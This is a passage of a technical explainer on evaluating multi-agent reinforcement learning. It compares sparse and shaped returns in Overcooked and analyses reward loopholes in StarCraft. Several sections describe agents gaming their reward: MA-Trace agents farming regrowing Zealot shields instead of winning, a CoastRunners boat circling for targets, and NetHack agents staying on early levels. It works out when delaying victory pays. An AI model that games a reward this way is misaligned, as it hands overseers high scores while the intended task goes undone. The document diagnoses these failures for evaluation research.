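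To score an agent, Wang and colleagues divide its return with a partner by the return of a specialist, an agent trained specifically to play with that partner. Suppose the specialist earns 40 points with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one, and the agent under test earns 40 and 100. Its scores are 1 and 0.5, which correctly show that it has more to learn about playing with the strong partner. But the ratio depends on how well the specialist learned, and it doesn't show the number of soups. Wang and colleagues also count events in each episode to choose a varied set of partners, and the same counts would work as a record of intermediate steps.

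Rutherford and colleagues normalise differently in their comparison of algorithms, dividing each run's score by the highest score that any algorithm achieved on the task. The best run in a kitchen therefore scores 1, even if it delivers only one soup.

### How an "episode return" curve can mislead

The following log is invented, and its figures are averages per episode. Two teams of cooks train with the usual bonus values. Team A's bonuses shrink to zero, as in the original Overcooked experiments, while Team B's stay constant. A soup counts as prepared once a cook has picked it up in a dish, by which point the team has earned all 17 bonus points for it.

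| Team and stage of training | Bonus weight | Soups prepared | Soups delivered | Sparse return | Bonus return | "Episode return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 1 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 85 | 125 |
| A, middle | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 80 | 42.5 | 122.5 |
| A, late | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B, early | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 51 | 111 |
| B, middle | 1 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 85 | 125 |
| B, late | 1 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 119 | 139 |

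Team A always prepares five soups and gradually learns to deliver all of them, but its curve falls from 125 to 100. Removing the bonuses lowers its score by 5 × 17 = 85 points. It would have to deliver at least five more soups to offset this, but it can add only three because it already delivered two of the five.

Team B's curve rises from 111 to 139 while its deliveries fall from three to one. From each stage to the next, it prepares two more soups, which earns it 34 points in bonuses, and delivers one fewer, which loses it 20, so its return rises by 14 points.

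An evaluator who keeps the version with the highest episode return would choose the early Team A and the late Team B, the worst version of each team. Comparing the teams at the end of training would be just as misleading, because B scores 139 with one soup while A scores 100 with five.

Logging the bonuses at full value, regardless of their weight in training, solves only part of the problem. Team A's curve would then rise from 125 to 185, but Team B's would stay the same. The sparse return ranks all six versions correctly.

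### Choosing a version by its test score

Choosing by sparse return avoids this mistake but can still exaggerate how good a team is. Researchers usually test a team many times during training, and some of those tests go well by luck. If they keep the version with the best test result and publish that same result, that luck inflates the published score.

Suppose a StarCraft team stops improving and has a 50% chance of winning each battle. Its trainers test it at 50 points in training, using 32 battles per test. The standard error of each test is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 32), or about 9 percentage points, so the best of the 50 tests will typically show a win rate of about 70%. With 100 battles per test, the best result would still be about 61%. To avoid this overestimate, the trainers can select a version using one set of battles and then measure its win rate on a new set.

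Papadopoulos and colleagues test policies on 100 episodes at a time and report, for each run, the policy from late in training with the highest test return. Some of their higher scores may therefore be slightly inflated by luck. Samvelyan and colleagues reduce this problem by plotting the win rate throughout training instead of reporting only the best point. ARMS tests the run with the median reward, which avoids picking the luckiest one. But its agents can earn a lot of reward while reaching few goals, so that run may not be typical in the number of goals it reaches.

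### A minimum record

An evaluation should report the sparse return, the bonus return by event and by agent, and the numbers of completions and invalid completions. It should also report the number of training seeds, the spread of results across them, and whether the agents sampled their actions or always took the most likely one. Readers can then check several explanations for a good or bad score.

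The sparse return lets a reader rule out bonuses as the main source of a high score. It should exclude bonuses even if the team trained with them, and the evaluation should state exactly what earns the reward, since delayed points for reaching waypoints can also be called sparse reward.

Splitting the bonus return by event shows where a team gets stuck. If a team earns bonuses for onions but none for dishes, the reader knows that it did start cooking. The log should record event counts or bonuses at full value, because annealed bonuses shrink to zero even when the agents keep taking the same steps. Potential-based bonuses also need separate event counts, because their sum doesn't measure progress.

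Separate figures for each agent help show whether one agent did all the work, but some software has discarded them. According to Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* announcement, the training library used to add up the agents' individual rewards in tasks such as Level-Based Foraging and give every agent the total. The updated version can keep them separate. Individual rewards can still miss an agent's contribution. For example, a cook who passes onions over a counter may earn no bonus for it.

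In tasks that reward partial success, such as Level-Based Foraging, evaluations need to report separately how many episodes end with the task complete. Without that count, a reader can't rule out that a team with a good average return leaves some food behind in most episodes.

Invalid completions are finished products that don't meet the task's requirements. In the version of Overcooked that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, delivering a soup with the wrong recipe earned 0 points, the same as delivering nothing. When a team has no sparse return, readers can tell from a count of wrong soups whether it learned to deliver soups but not to follow the recipe.

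A training seed is the number that sets the random choices in one training run, so several seeds mean several independently trained teams. Reporting the number of seeds lets a reader rule out a result that rests on one lucky run. Repeated tests of the same team don't show how often training would produce a similar one. ARMS reports the spread of its goal counts only across such tests, using one selected policy per setting, but its learning curves cover ten training runs.

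The spread shows whether the average describes a typical run. If five runs deliver 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 soups, the mean is 3 and the median is 5, and neither shows that two runs delivered nothing. In one kitchen, Papadopoulos and colleagues report 300 ± 300 points for QMIX, which suggests large differences between runs but doesn't show how many runs delivered any soup. With only five or ten runs, researchers can list every result.

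Papers also differ in how they report spread. Samvelyan and colleagues show the range of the middle half of five runs, while Papadopoulos and colleagues give a 75% confidence interval for five. Wang and colleagues recommend 95% intervals. With five runs, a 75% interval is about half as wide as a 95% interval calculated from the same results, so whether two teams look clearly different can depend on which interval a paper uses.

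Finally, the same policy can succeed or fail depending on how it chooses actions in the test. Suppose two foragers stand next to an item that they must load at the same moment, and each loads with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.6. If they sample their actions, both load on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of steps, so they collect the item after about six steps on average. If they are greedy and always take the most likely action, they wait forever. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy agents load immediately, while agents that sample need almost three steps on average. Samvelyan and colleagues specify greedy actions for their tests. Readers who know which method each evaluation used can tell whether it might explain a difference between two published scores.

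## Reading the difference between the scores: an Overcooked example

Powell and colleagues published a sparse and a shaped score for the same teams in three Overcooked kitchens. In one kitchen, the two scores rank the teams identically. In another, the team with the highest shaped score ranks fourth in soups delivered.

### The experiment

The researchers wanted to train agents that work well with partners whose designers chose different bonuses. They describe a set of bonuses by six weights, each between 0 and 10. Three weights reward events: placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The other three reward an agent for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. For each team, they chose ten sets of weights in one of four ways:

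- Random draws every weight at random.
- Stratified Grid divides the range of each weight into ten equal parts and takes one value from each part, so that the ten sets cover the whole range.
- Surrogate Network uses a small neural network that learned from 41 earlier training runs to predict sparse return from the six weights. The network rates 1,000 random sets, and the researchers keep those with the best predictions.
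- LLM-Based gives the same 41 results, along with code for the game, to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asks for ten sets that will perform well and produce varied behaviour.

For each set of weights, they used an existing method called TrajeDi to train a group of varied policies and one agent that learned to play well with the whole group. The ten resulting agents, one from each set, then control a single cook as an ensemble. At every step they vote, and the cook takes the most popular action.

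For comparison, the researchers tested a single TrajeDi agent trained on one basic set of bonuses, an ensemble of ten such agents, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced HSP in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. HSP trains an agent with a pool of partners, some with randomly chosen preferences, such as for picking up dishes.

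The ensemble with identical bonuses is the most useful comparison because it separates the effect of voting from the effect of varying the bonuses. In the Random3 kitchen, voting alone raised the sparse return from 20.6 to 67.4, and varying the bonuses raised it further, to 131.4 with the best method. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Surrogate Network and LLM-Based used 41 earlier training runs that the other methods did not need.

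In the tests, each cook worked with unfamiliar partners that had trained on randomly chosen bonuses. These partners learned with MAPPO, a standard algorithm that does not prepare agents for new teammates. Powell and colleagues used 10 random seeds, with 40 runs of 40,000 steps per seed. The published averages are presumably per 400-step episode, since 131.4 points in 40,000 steps would mean fewer than seven soups in 100 episodes.

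The paper does not say whether each seed involved training a new team, so the margins of error, below two points for every ensemble, may reflect only repeated tests of the same teams.

Random3 is a single room where the cooks can choose whether to cooperate. Random0\_Medium and Unident\_S have separate areas with different resources, and Powell and colleagues describe them as forcing or strongly encouraging cooperation.

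| Method | Random3, sparse | Random3, shaped | Unident\_S, sparse | Unident\_S, shaped | Random0\_Medium, sparse | Random0\_Medium, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Based | 104.1 | 90.1 | 72.5 | 56.9 | 47.1 | 146.1 |
| Surrogate Network | 123.2 | 103.0 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 59.3 | 141.5 |
| Stratified Grid | 131.4 | 107.4 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 136.0 |
| Random | 85.6 | 72.5 | 54.2 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
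| Ensemble, identical bonuses | 67.4 | 55.9 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 36.2 | 73.1 |
| HSP | 26.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 38.8 |
| Single TrajeDi agent | 20.6 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 15.0 | 32.6 |

In Random3, each of the seven methods has the same rank on both scores. In Random0\_Medium, LLM-Based ranks first on the shaped score but fourth on the sparse score, behind Surrogate Network, Stratified Grid and even Random. Its shaped score in this kitchen was 100% higher than that of the ensemble with identical bonuses, but its sparse score was only 30% higher.

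### What the shaped score contains

Powell and colleagues do not define their shaped score, which could be either the bonus return or the total return. It is most likely the bonus return alone. The total return adds bonuses to the sparse return, and none of the six weights can be negative, so the total can never be lower than the sparse return. But six of the seven shaped scores in Random3 are lower than the sparse scores, as are five of the seven in Unident\_S.

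The number of points each step earned in the tests is also unknown. The experiment used Wang and colleagues' ZSC-Eval software, which is built on code from Yu and colleagues. The onion kitchens in Yu and colleagues' study had the usual values, so an ordinary soup there brings 3 × 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 points in bonuses for 20 points in task reward, a ratio of 0.85.

The Random3 results fit these values well. The five ensembles earned between 0.82 and 0.87 bonus points per point of task reward. Scoring each ensemble with its own training weights would have made the ratios much higher and less alike. The average Surrogate Network weights were 9.6 for placing an ingredient, 9.5 for a dish and 9.7 for a soup, or 48 points per soup, which gives a ratio of 2.4 even without the bonuses for standing near things. The average Stratified Grid weights give 20.8 points per soup and a ratio of 1.04.

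The published weights also raise a small doubt about whether Stratified Grid covers the range evenly. If the method takes one value from each tenth of the range from 0 to 10, the average must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, but the reported average for placing an ingredient is 3.5. Its good results may therefore not be due to perfectly even coverage.

The recipes the cooks used are less certain. Wang and colleagues provide one version of the game with a single recipe and another with several. In the second, soups can contain two or three ingredients and earn different rewards, so 17 to 20 would no longer be the usual ratio. Their instructions give a kitchen called random3\_m as an example. If the "m" stands for multiple recipes, plain Random3 is the onion-only version, but this is a guess from a file name. Powell and colleagues describe Overcooked as having chopping, extra points for early orders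 and penalties for late ones, but these rules belong to the commercial game, and the usual research version has none of them.

### Surplus bonus

The ratio of 17 to 20 gives a simple yardstick for other results. A team's surplus bonus is the part of its bonus return that exceeds what its delivered soups would normally have brought:

surplus bonus = bonus return − 0.85 × sparse return

For the two cooks who delivered one soup and left three on a counter, this is 68 − 0.85 × 20 = 51, which is the total of the bonuses for the three abandoned soups.

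Powell and colleagues do not calculate ratios or surpluses. The figures below come from applying the yardstick to their published averages, assuming that the shaped score is the bonus return and that the usual bonus values apply.

| Method | Ratio, Random3 | Ratio, Unident\_S | Ratio, Random0\_Medium | Surplus bonus, Random0\_Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Based | 0.87 | 0.78 | 3.10 | 106 |
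| Surrogate Network | 0.84 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 91 |
| Stratified Grid | 0.82 | 0.96 | 2.32 | 86 |
| Random | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 52 |
| Ensemble, identical bonuses | 0.83 | 1.10 | 2.02 | 42 |
| HSP | 0.91 | 0.82 | 2.62 | 26 |
| Single TrajeDi agent | 1.01 | 1.08 | 2.17 | 20 |

In Random0\_Medium, LLM-Based delivered 2.4 soups per episode (47.1 ÷ 20), which would normally bring 40 points in bonuses. It earned 146, or 106 more. The team could earn that extra amount by preparing and plating about six more soups without serving them.

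Onions left in the pots at the end of an episode cannot explain a surplus this large. A pot holds three onions, so two full pots account for only 18 points, and the cooks cannot add more until someone empties a pot. If the usual bonuses apply, the team must also have picked up soups it did not deliver or dishes it did not use.

The ratio and the surplus are both worth calculating. HSP has the second-highest ratio in this kitchen but one of the smallest surpluses, because it earned few points of either kind.

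Small differences from 0.85 mean little. Soups left unfinished at the end of an episode raise the ratio. The ratio can also fall below 0.85 when the scoring is correct, because the usual rules reward picking up a dish only when one is needed. If a cook picks up the dish at another time, the soup earns only 14 shaped points, a ratio of 0.70. Some versions of the game never reward picking up a dish. CoGrid, another software library that includes Overcooked, lists 3 points for an onion, 5 for a soup in a dish and 20 for a delivery, so its ordinary ratio is also 0.70.

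The bonus values can differ between kitchens even within one study. Yu and colleagues gave no bonus for ingredients in the Many Orders kitchen, where a soup brought only 8 points in bonuses. In the final stage of training in another kitchen, Distant Tomato, they gave 10 points for picking up a tomato at a useful moment. If Powell and colleagues used more generous bonuses in Random0\_Medium than in Random3, the yardstick of 0.85 overstates the surplus for every team in Random0\_Medium.

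But generous bonuses alone would not explain why the ratios in Random0\_Medium differ so much between methods. If all the teams cooked the same recipe without waste and were scored by the same rules, their ratios would be about the same. Even if the lowest ratio, 1.91 for Random, were normal for this kitchen, the soups that LLM-Based delivered would account for only 1.91 × 47.1 = 90 of its 146 points, leaving a surplus of 56.

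### Possible causes in Random0\_Medium

The published scores do not show which teammate collected the surplus. Each team paired an ensemble with a partner that had been trained differently, and the shaped score does not separate their contributions. A partner trained with a high weight for picking up soups might have kept picking them up whether or not anyone delivered them.

The layout may also help explain why all seven methods have high ratios in Random0\_Medium. As Powell and colleagues describe it, this kitchen resembles one that Wang and colleagues call Bothway Coordination, although it is not clear from the names that they are the same. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach onions and pots, but the dishes and the serving counter are on one side. A cook on the other side can earn onion bonuses alone but depends on the partner to serve the soup.

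Another possible cause is that LLM-Based favoured weights that produced large bonus totals. The results given to the language model included a set of weights with a "best\_reward" of 469. As a sparse return, this would mean more than 23 soups per episode, so it probably includes bonuses. The language model's written explanation gives priority to the sets with the highest values, whereas Surrogate Network selects weights by predicted sparse return. But this preference cannot be the whole explanation, because LLM-Based has the lowest ratio of all the methods in Unident\_S.

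It is also unclear whether the agents still had a reason to collect bonuses by the end of training. Powell and colleagues do not say whether they annealed the bonuses. Yu and colleagues did, but an annealing schedule can have little effect. The first of their two training stages lasted 10 million steps, while the schedule would have taken 100 million steps to reach zero, so the bonuses were still at 90% of their original value when that stage ended.

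Testing the agents with familiar partners would narrow down the causes. Powell and colleagues ran short tests of this kind every 20 million steps, pairing agents that had trained on the same bonuses, but published the curves only for Random3. If the same ensembles delivered many more soups with familiar partners in Random0\_Medium, the mismatch between partners would be the likely cause. If they left just as many soups unserved, the bonuses or the training itself would be a more likely cause.

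### A guide to four patterns

#### Both scores are low

A team with low scores may not have learned the basic steps. In Random3, the single TrajeDi agent and its partners averaged about one soup per episode and had almost no surplus, so they prepared few soups that they didn't serve.

But two competent cooks can also score low by getting in each other's way. When Yu and colleagues asked people to play with their agents in Coordination Ring, players complained most about blocked paths. Some agents would pick up a dish and wait beside a pot that was still cooking. If the human player needed to get past, these agents neither moved aside nor took another route.

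An unfamiliar partner can also lead an agent into situations it never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most failures with new partners in Overcooked to this, rather than to more sophisticated coordination problems. The researchers tested this explanation by adding to the training some situations that an agent might encounter with unfamiliar partners. Low scores with a new partner are therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot coordinate.

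Finally, the bonus score may miss steps the team has learned, either because no bonus covers them or because the log uses annealed values.

An evaluator can begin by counting events and testing each agent with its training partner. If the agents make soup with their training partners but not with new ones, they know the steps, and the problem is the new pairing.

#### Bonuses are high but completions are few

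This pattern shows that the team performs rewarded steps that do not lead to finished tasks. The cause could be the partners, the design of the bonuses or unfinished learning, and the pattern does not show which. The same gap can appear in StarCraft when agents earn points for damage without winning the battle.

The bonuses may favour unfinished work, the rule for assigning credit may reward the wrong cook, or learning may have stopped too early. Comparing the team with a simple program that completes the task can help distinguish a bad bonus from incomplete learning.

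An unsuitable partner can cause the same pattern even if both agents are capable. In Distant Tomato, soups made only of onions or only of tomatoes earn 20 points, but mixed soups earn nothing. Yu and colleagues paired an agent trained by fictitious co-play with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. The agent kept adding onions, and the pair averaged 14 points. An HSP agent averaged 278 points with the same partner, so success with that partner was possible. The first agent could also cook, since it averaged 351 points with human players.

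Event counts help locate the problem. Many onions placed in pots but few soup pickups suggest that the pots are full and nobody is fetching dishes. Many soup pickups but few deliveries suggest that soups are ending up on counters. If every count is close to what the deliveries required, the apparent surplus probably comes from the scoring, such as unusual bonus values or points for standing near a pot.

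#### Both scores are high

Stratified Grid, the best ensemble in Random3, delivered 6.6 soups per episode with its partners and had a ratio of 0.82. This is good evidence that the teams finished the soups they started, but it does not show that both cooks contributed, because one cook who makes and serves every soup alone also earns 17 points in bonuses for every 20 points in task reward.

Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in their tests with people. Human players felt uncomfortable when an agent was so fast that they could contribute little to the score, so the researchers made each agent wait seven steps before every action. They also calculated each player's share of the onions placed in pots and of the soups delivered, which is an easy way to detect a cook who does everything.

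Equal shares don't prove cooperation either, because the cooks may be working side by side without helping each other. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, each cook has a separate area and can make soup there alone. Wang and colleagues found that even agents trained only in self-play did well in this kitchen with unfamiliar partners, which suggests it requires little adaptation.

#### The two scores rank teams differently

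The sparse and shaped scores may rank two methods differently by chance. In Unident\_S, HSP has a higher sparse score than the single TrajeDi agent (24.9 ± 6.4 against 22.5 ± 8.6) but a lower shaped score. The shaped scores are similarly uncertain, so there is no good reason to rank either method first.

In Random0\_Medium, LLM-Based trails Random by only 2.2 points on the sparse score, or about one soup in nine episodes. The reported margins of error do not overlap, but the order could still change if the researchers trained both teams again. LLM-Based trails Surrogate Network by 12.2 points, or about three soups in every five episodes. The evidence that LLM-Based delivered fewer soups than the best methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that it belongs in fourth place.

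The rankings can also differ because one team needs fewer rewarded steps to complete a task. In Unident\_S, LLM-Based delivered slightly more than Stratified Grid but earned about 10 fewer bonus points. Its ratio was 0.78, compared with 0.96 for Stratified Grid. The lower shaped score might reflect dishes a cook fetched early without a bonus, or fewer unfinished soups at the end. Ranking the teams by shaped score would penalise LLM-Based for a difference that did not reduce its deliveries.

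The choice of bonus weights can also change which team scores higher. Suppose one team places 30 onions and picks up 6 soups, while another places 21 onions and picks up 9. With 3 points for an onion and 5 for a soup, the first team leads 120 to 108. If a soup is worth 15 points instead, the second team leads 198 to 180. Neither result shows which team delivered more soups.

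## High reward without victory in StarCraft

A team that has a high bonus return but completes few tasks may be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly, which is the first thing to check. The default reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge allows this, because agents can keep earning points by damaging the same enemy, as long as they don't kill it.

According to *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight reimplementation of the benchmark, agents earn one point of reward, before scaling, for each point of damage. Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, have a shield that attackers must remove before they can reduce the unit's health. The shield grows back after the unit has avoided damage for a while, so the agents can shoot it down again for the same points.

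Deducting a point for each shield point that grows back would make this loop worthless, but the default reward has no such deduction. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) describes the reward at each step as zero or positive. The damage bonus therefore fails the loop test for potential-based shaping, and the best policy under this reward is not guaranteed to win battles.

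### What the designers saw

In *AI Finds A Way*, Mikayel Samvelyan, the benchmark's lead author, describes agents that repeatedly held back when they could have killed Protoss units, let the units' shields recover and attacked again. The account doesn't name a map or give any scores, so it is unclear how often this happened or how many battles the agents lost because of it.

*AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers patched the exploit but does not explain how they changed the reward. It also describes a second surprise, recalled by Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers. The rewards were rising, so the researchers assumed the agents were learning to win. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's own scripted AI then took over the units and fought fairly well. The researchers changed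 how the software handled this boundary so that the scripted AI could no longer take over.

The order of events is uncertain. *AI Finds A Way* places the second exploit after the shield patch, but Foerster dates it to the first experiments, which used no reward shaping. If he is right, the reward depended only on winning and losing, so the rising reward reflected real victories that the scripted AI had won. Comparing bonus return with sparse return could not have revealed this problem, which the researchers found by watching the agents play.

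In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under attack fires back automatically. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' units in the published benchmark, so that the agents have to order every attack themselves.

### The MA-Trace experiment

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence of shield farming. The paper introduces MA-Trace, a learning algorithm that gathers experience from many parallel simulations, and tests it on 14 StarCraft battles with ten training runs each.

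In one of these battles, called 3s\_vs\_5z, three Stalkers controlled by agents face five Zealots controlled by the game. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots fight at close range, where they are much stronger. The Stalkers can win by kiting, which means shooting while the Zealots are far away and retreating when they come close.

MA-Trace had a median win rate of 0% in this battle, compared with 100% for MAPPO and 98% for QMIX. In the other 13 battles, its medians ranged from 78% to 100%.

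In the example training curves that Zawalski and colleagues plot, the team was soon winning almost every battle. Later its return rose quickly, while its win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to keep the Zealots alive in order to go on damaging their shields.

Two other explanations fit the curves less well. One is that the standard MA-Trace agents have no memory and act only on what they currently observe. The researchers mention this battle as a possible exception to their finding that such agents can master every task, but the agents had already won it almost every time, so a lack of memory did not prevent them from winning. The other is that the training became unstable and destroyed what the agents had learned, but the return would then probably have fallen along with the win rate.

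Zawalski and colleagues plot return and win rate together for only one example, and they don't report how long the battles lasted or how much of the damage was to regrown shields. The middle half of the ten runs ended with a win rate of 0%, so the final failure was typical, but some runs may never have learned to win in the first place.

The published score also depended on when training stopped. A typical MA-Trace experiment ran for about 20 hours, but the researchers extended the final runs to three days, or about 300 million steps. If they had stopped the example run at its best win rate, this battle would have looked like another success. Choosing the version with the highest return would have given them one that farmed shields.

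Agents trained with a damage bonus don't always find this loophole. *SMACv2* (2022) cites near-perfect win rates on most of the original battles as a reason for introducing a successor to the benchmark. A good result with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe with another, or with the same algorithm after longer training.

### Did the patch apply?

Zawalski and colleagues report using version 4.10, but this number refers to StarCraft II, not the benchmark's own code, so it doesn't show whether the reward code included the designers' patch. According to the installation guide for WhiRL's *SMAC*, the official software, the original benchmark results came from version 4.6.2 of the game, and performance is not always comparable between versions.

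The agents' behaviour is more informative. If the researchers' explanation of it is right, the reward still included points for regrown shields in 2021, two years after the benchmark's release. Either their copy lacked the patch or the patch did not close the loophole.

The benchmark's list of reported problems also suggests that the reward needed further work. An undated copy of the list on Ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open-source software, includes a proposed change called "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". The title suggests that a team could earn points while enemy shields recharged, as well as when it shot them down again. The proposal was still open in that copy, as was a separate report of a bug in the reward function.

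Researchers can test their own copy of the benchmark by letting the agents damage a Zealot's shield, moving the agents out of range and logging the reward while the shield recovers. The reward should be zero, or negative if it deducts points for recovery. They can then have the agents damage the shield again and check whether they earn the same points a second time.

### When prolonging a battle pays

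The reward scale makes it possible to calculate when agents gain by not winning. Besides the points for damage, the unscaled reward includes 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. A Zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, so the most that the Stalkers can earn without any regrowth is:

| Source of reward | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to five Zealots | 750 | 15 |
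| Five kills | 50 | 1 |
| Victory | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

Five full shields total 250 points, worth a reward of 5 after scaling. If the Stalkers let all five recover once and shoot them down again, this earns them more than the bonus for winning.

In principle, they could collect both by farming shields for most of the battle and winning at the end. What matters is whether they gain by putting off the victory for one more step. Suppose the Stalkers have already worn down the Zealots' health. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, a Stalker's shot removes 12 points of a Zealot's health, so eight shots leave a Zealot with 4. If k Zealots are alive in this condition with their shields down, finishing them off earns

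V = 200 + k × (10 + 4) = 200 + 14k

before scaling. Zawalski and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so waiting one step reduces the value of this reward by 1%. Waiting therefore pays if the team can earn more than 0.01V per step from shields. If the shields keep recovering at the same rate, the comparison comes out the same way at every later step, and the team never has a reason to finish.

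A shot removes 13 points from a shield, so three shots remove 39 points without touching the Zealot's health. If the Stalkers do this to each surviving Zealot once per cycle, prolonging the battle pays as long as the cycle is short enough:

| Zealots kept alive | Reward for finishing them | Shield damage needed per step | Longest cycle that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 2.14 | 18 steps |
| 3 | 242 | 2.42 | 48 steps |
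| 5 | 270 | 2.70 | 72 steps |

If one Zealot is left, its shield has to recover within 18 steps, including the delay before it starts to grow. If five are left, the agents can wait up to 72 steps for each shield, because they can shoot some Zealots while the others recover. This gives them a reason to keep several enemies alive, although the calculation leaves out the added danger and the time needed for the final shots. If shield growth also earns points, as the proposed code change implies, cycles up to twice as long could be worthwhile.

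A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. At 0.999, waiting one step reduces the reward for finishing by only 0.1%, so with five Zealots alive, 0.27 points of shield damage per step would be enough to offset the delay. Designers often raise the discount factor to give distant goals such as victory more weight, but here it also makes agents more likely to postpone victory.

By the same calculation, raising the victory bonus from 200 to 600 points would increase the damage needed with five Zealots from 2.70 to 6.70 points per step. Shield farming would then be worthwhile only if each cycle took no more than 29 steps. But a bonus large enough for this battle may be too small for one with more enemies or faster recovery.

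The reward can also penalise the team for the damage it takes. *UneVEn* (2020) used a version that does this and also penalises the loss of the team's own units. Such a penalty lowers the reward for staying near dangerous enemies, but it has little effect on Stalkers that kite well enough to avoid being hit.

Rewarding kills instead of damage removes the loop because a dead Zealot doesn't come back. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) includes a kill-based reward in its comparison of StarCraft-like training rewards. Some researchers also call kill-based rewards "sparse". In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the "sparse" StarCraft setting gives 10 points for each kill as well as the 200 for victory.

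### Why the team didn't win at the end

The calculation doesn't explain why the MA-Trace teams had a median win rate of zero. A team that farms shields until just before the time limit and then kills the Zealots would earn more than one that lets time run out, so an ideal team would have both a high return and a high win rate.

The agents probably could not tell when to stop farming the shield and finish the enemy. The observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list include the positions, health and shields of nearby units, but no clock, and an agent without memory cannot count steps. To such an agent, a Zealot with a full shield looks the same at step 20 as it does just before the time limit.

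Killing several Zealots also takes time, so agents that keep all five alive may be unable to finish them in the last few steps, even if they know that time is running out. Adding a clock to the observations could still raise the win rate without removing the incentive to prolong the battle. An evaluator who saw a good win rate might then overlook the shield farming, although the battles would be much longer than necessary.

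### Scores and victories in other games

The full game of StarCraft II has a similar problem. Players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies before they can defeat an opponent. The game keeps a running score of what each player has built up, which researchers can use as a training reward because it changes long before anyone wins. But a player can raise this score by mining and building without ever attacking, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more wins.

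*AI Finds A Way* describes two single-player games in which agents did pursue the score instead of the goal. One is NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player has to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. In the other game, the boat race CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course but scored about 20% more than human players.

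These loops depend on the rules of the game as well as on the reward. If the targets in CoastRunners had not reappeared, the boat would have had to follow the course to keep earning points. In StarCraft, the damage bonus is much less likely to cause a loop when enemies don't recover.

Small penalties can also cancel the reward for repeatedly hitting an opponent and letting it heal. In Battle, a large-team game from the software organisation Farama, a hit removes 2 health points and the target recovers 0.1 per turn, so the damage takes 20 turns to heal. By default, an agent gains 0.2 points for a successful hit, and loses 0.1 for each attack and 0.005 for each turn. If it hits one opponent every 20 turns, it gains a net 0.1 from each attack and loses 0.1 in turn penalties. An agent that can reach several wounded opponents could still gain points by alternating between them.

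### What this failure shows about cooperation

The MA-Trace agents may have coordinated well on prolonging the fight, even as their win rate fell. To keep earning points from shields, the Stalkers have to stay alive, avoid being caught and leave damaged Zealots alone long enough to recover. If one Stalker attacks too soon, it can interrupt the recovery that the others are waiting for.

The return alone cannot confirm this. One skilled Stalker might have done most of the fighting while the others stayed away or died early. A log of the damage each agent dealt, the enemies it attacked and how long it survived would help show whether all three took part.

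In another battle, MA-Trace did learn a joint strategy in which agents had different roles. In corridor, six Zealots controlled by agents face 24 weaker Zerglings. Zawalski and colleagues describe how one or two Zealots drew most of the enemies away and sacrificed themselves while the others hid in a corner. The hidden group then attacked the Zerglings from behind. The team had a median win rate of 91%.

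The result in 3s\_vs\_5z is therefore better evidence of a faulty reward than of an inability to cooperate. A researcher could test this by continuing to train the shield-farming team with a reward for victory alone. If the team quickly started winning again, it would have kept most of the necessary skills. If it did not, the long period of shield farming might have made it forget how to finish a battle, and an earlier version would be a better starting point.

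### Signs of a bonus collected repeatedly

The clearest warning in the MA-Trace experiment came late in training, when the win rate fell while the return rose. Evaluators can see this only if they continue training after the win rate peaks and plot both scores over the whole run.

Unusually high returns are another sign. Without regrowth, a win in 3s\_vs\_5z earns exactly 20 points, and a defeat earns at most about 15.8, when the team kills four Zealots and leaves the fifth with one health point. A higher return in a lost battle must include points for repeated damage or for the regrowth itself, so evaluators should report returns from won and lost battles separately.

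A return slightly above 20 in a won battle is less worrying. *SMAClite* notes that recovery can push returns above the intended maximum, and Stalkers that retreat from Zealots may unintentionally give the Zealots' shields time to grow back. The total damage dealt is easier to interpret. The five Zealots start with 750 points of health and shields, so if a team deals 1,500 points of damage in one battle, at least half of it went to shields that had grown back.

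Longer episodes can be a sign of the same problem, especially if more battles end because time runs out. But length alone is not enough evidence, because kiting takes a long time even when it works. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX on this battle, it reached a median win rate of only 31%, and they suggested that the longer episodes made it harder to learn which actions had helped.

In early experiments on the corridor map, Samvelyan and colleagues found that their agents settled for damaging enemies instead of first moving to a narrow passage where the Zerglings could not surround them. All three algorithms they tested had a median win rate of zero. Unlike the MA-Trace team in 3s\_vs\_5z, which learned to win and then stopped, these agents never found a reliable way to win, so better exploration was a reasonable remedy.

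## Worthless soups and misplaced credit in Overcooked

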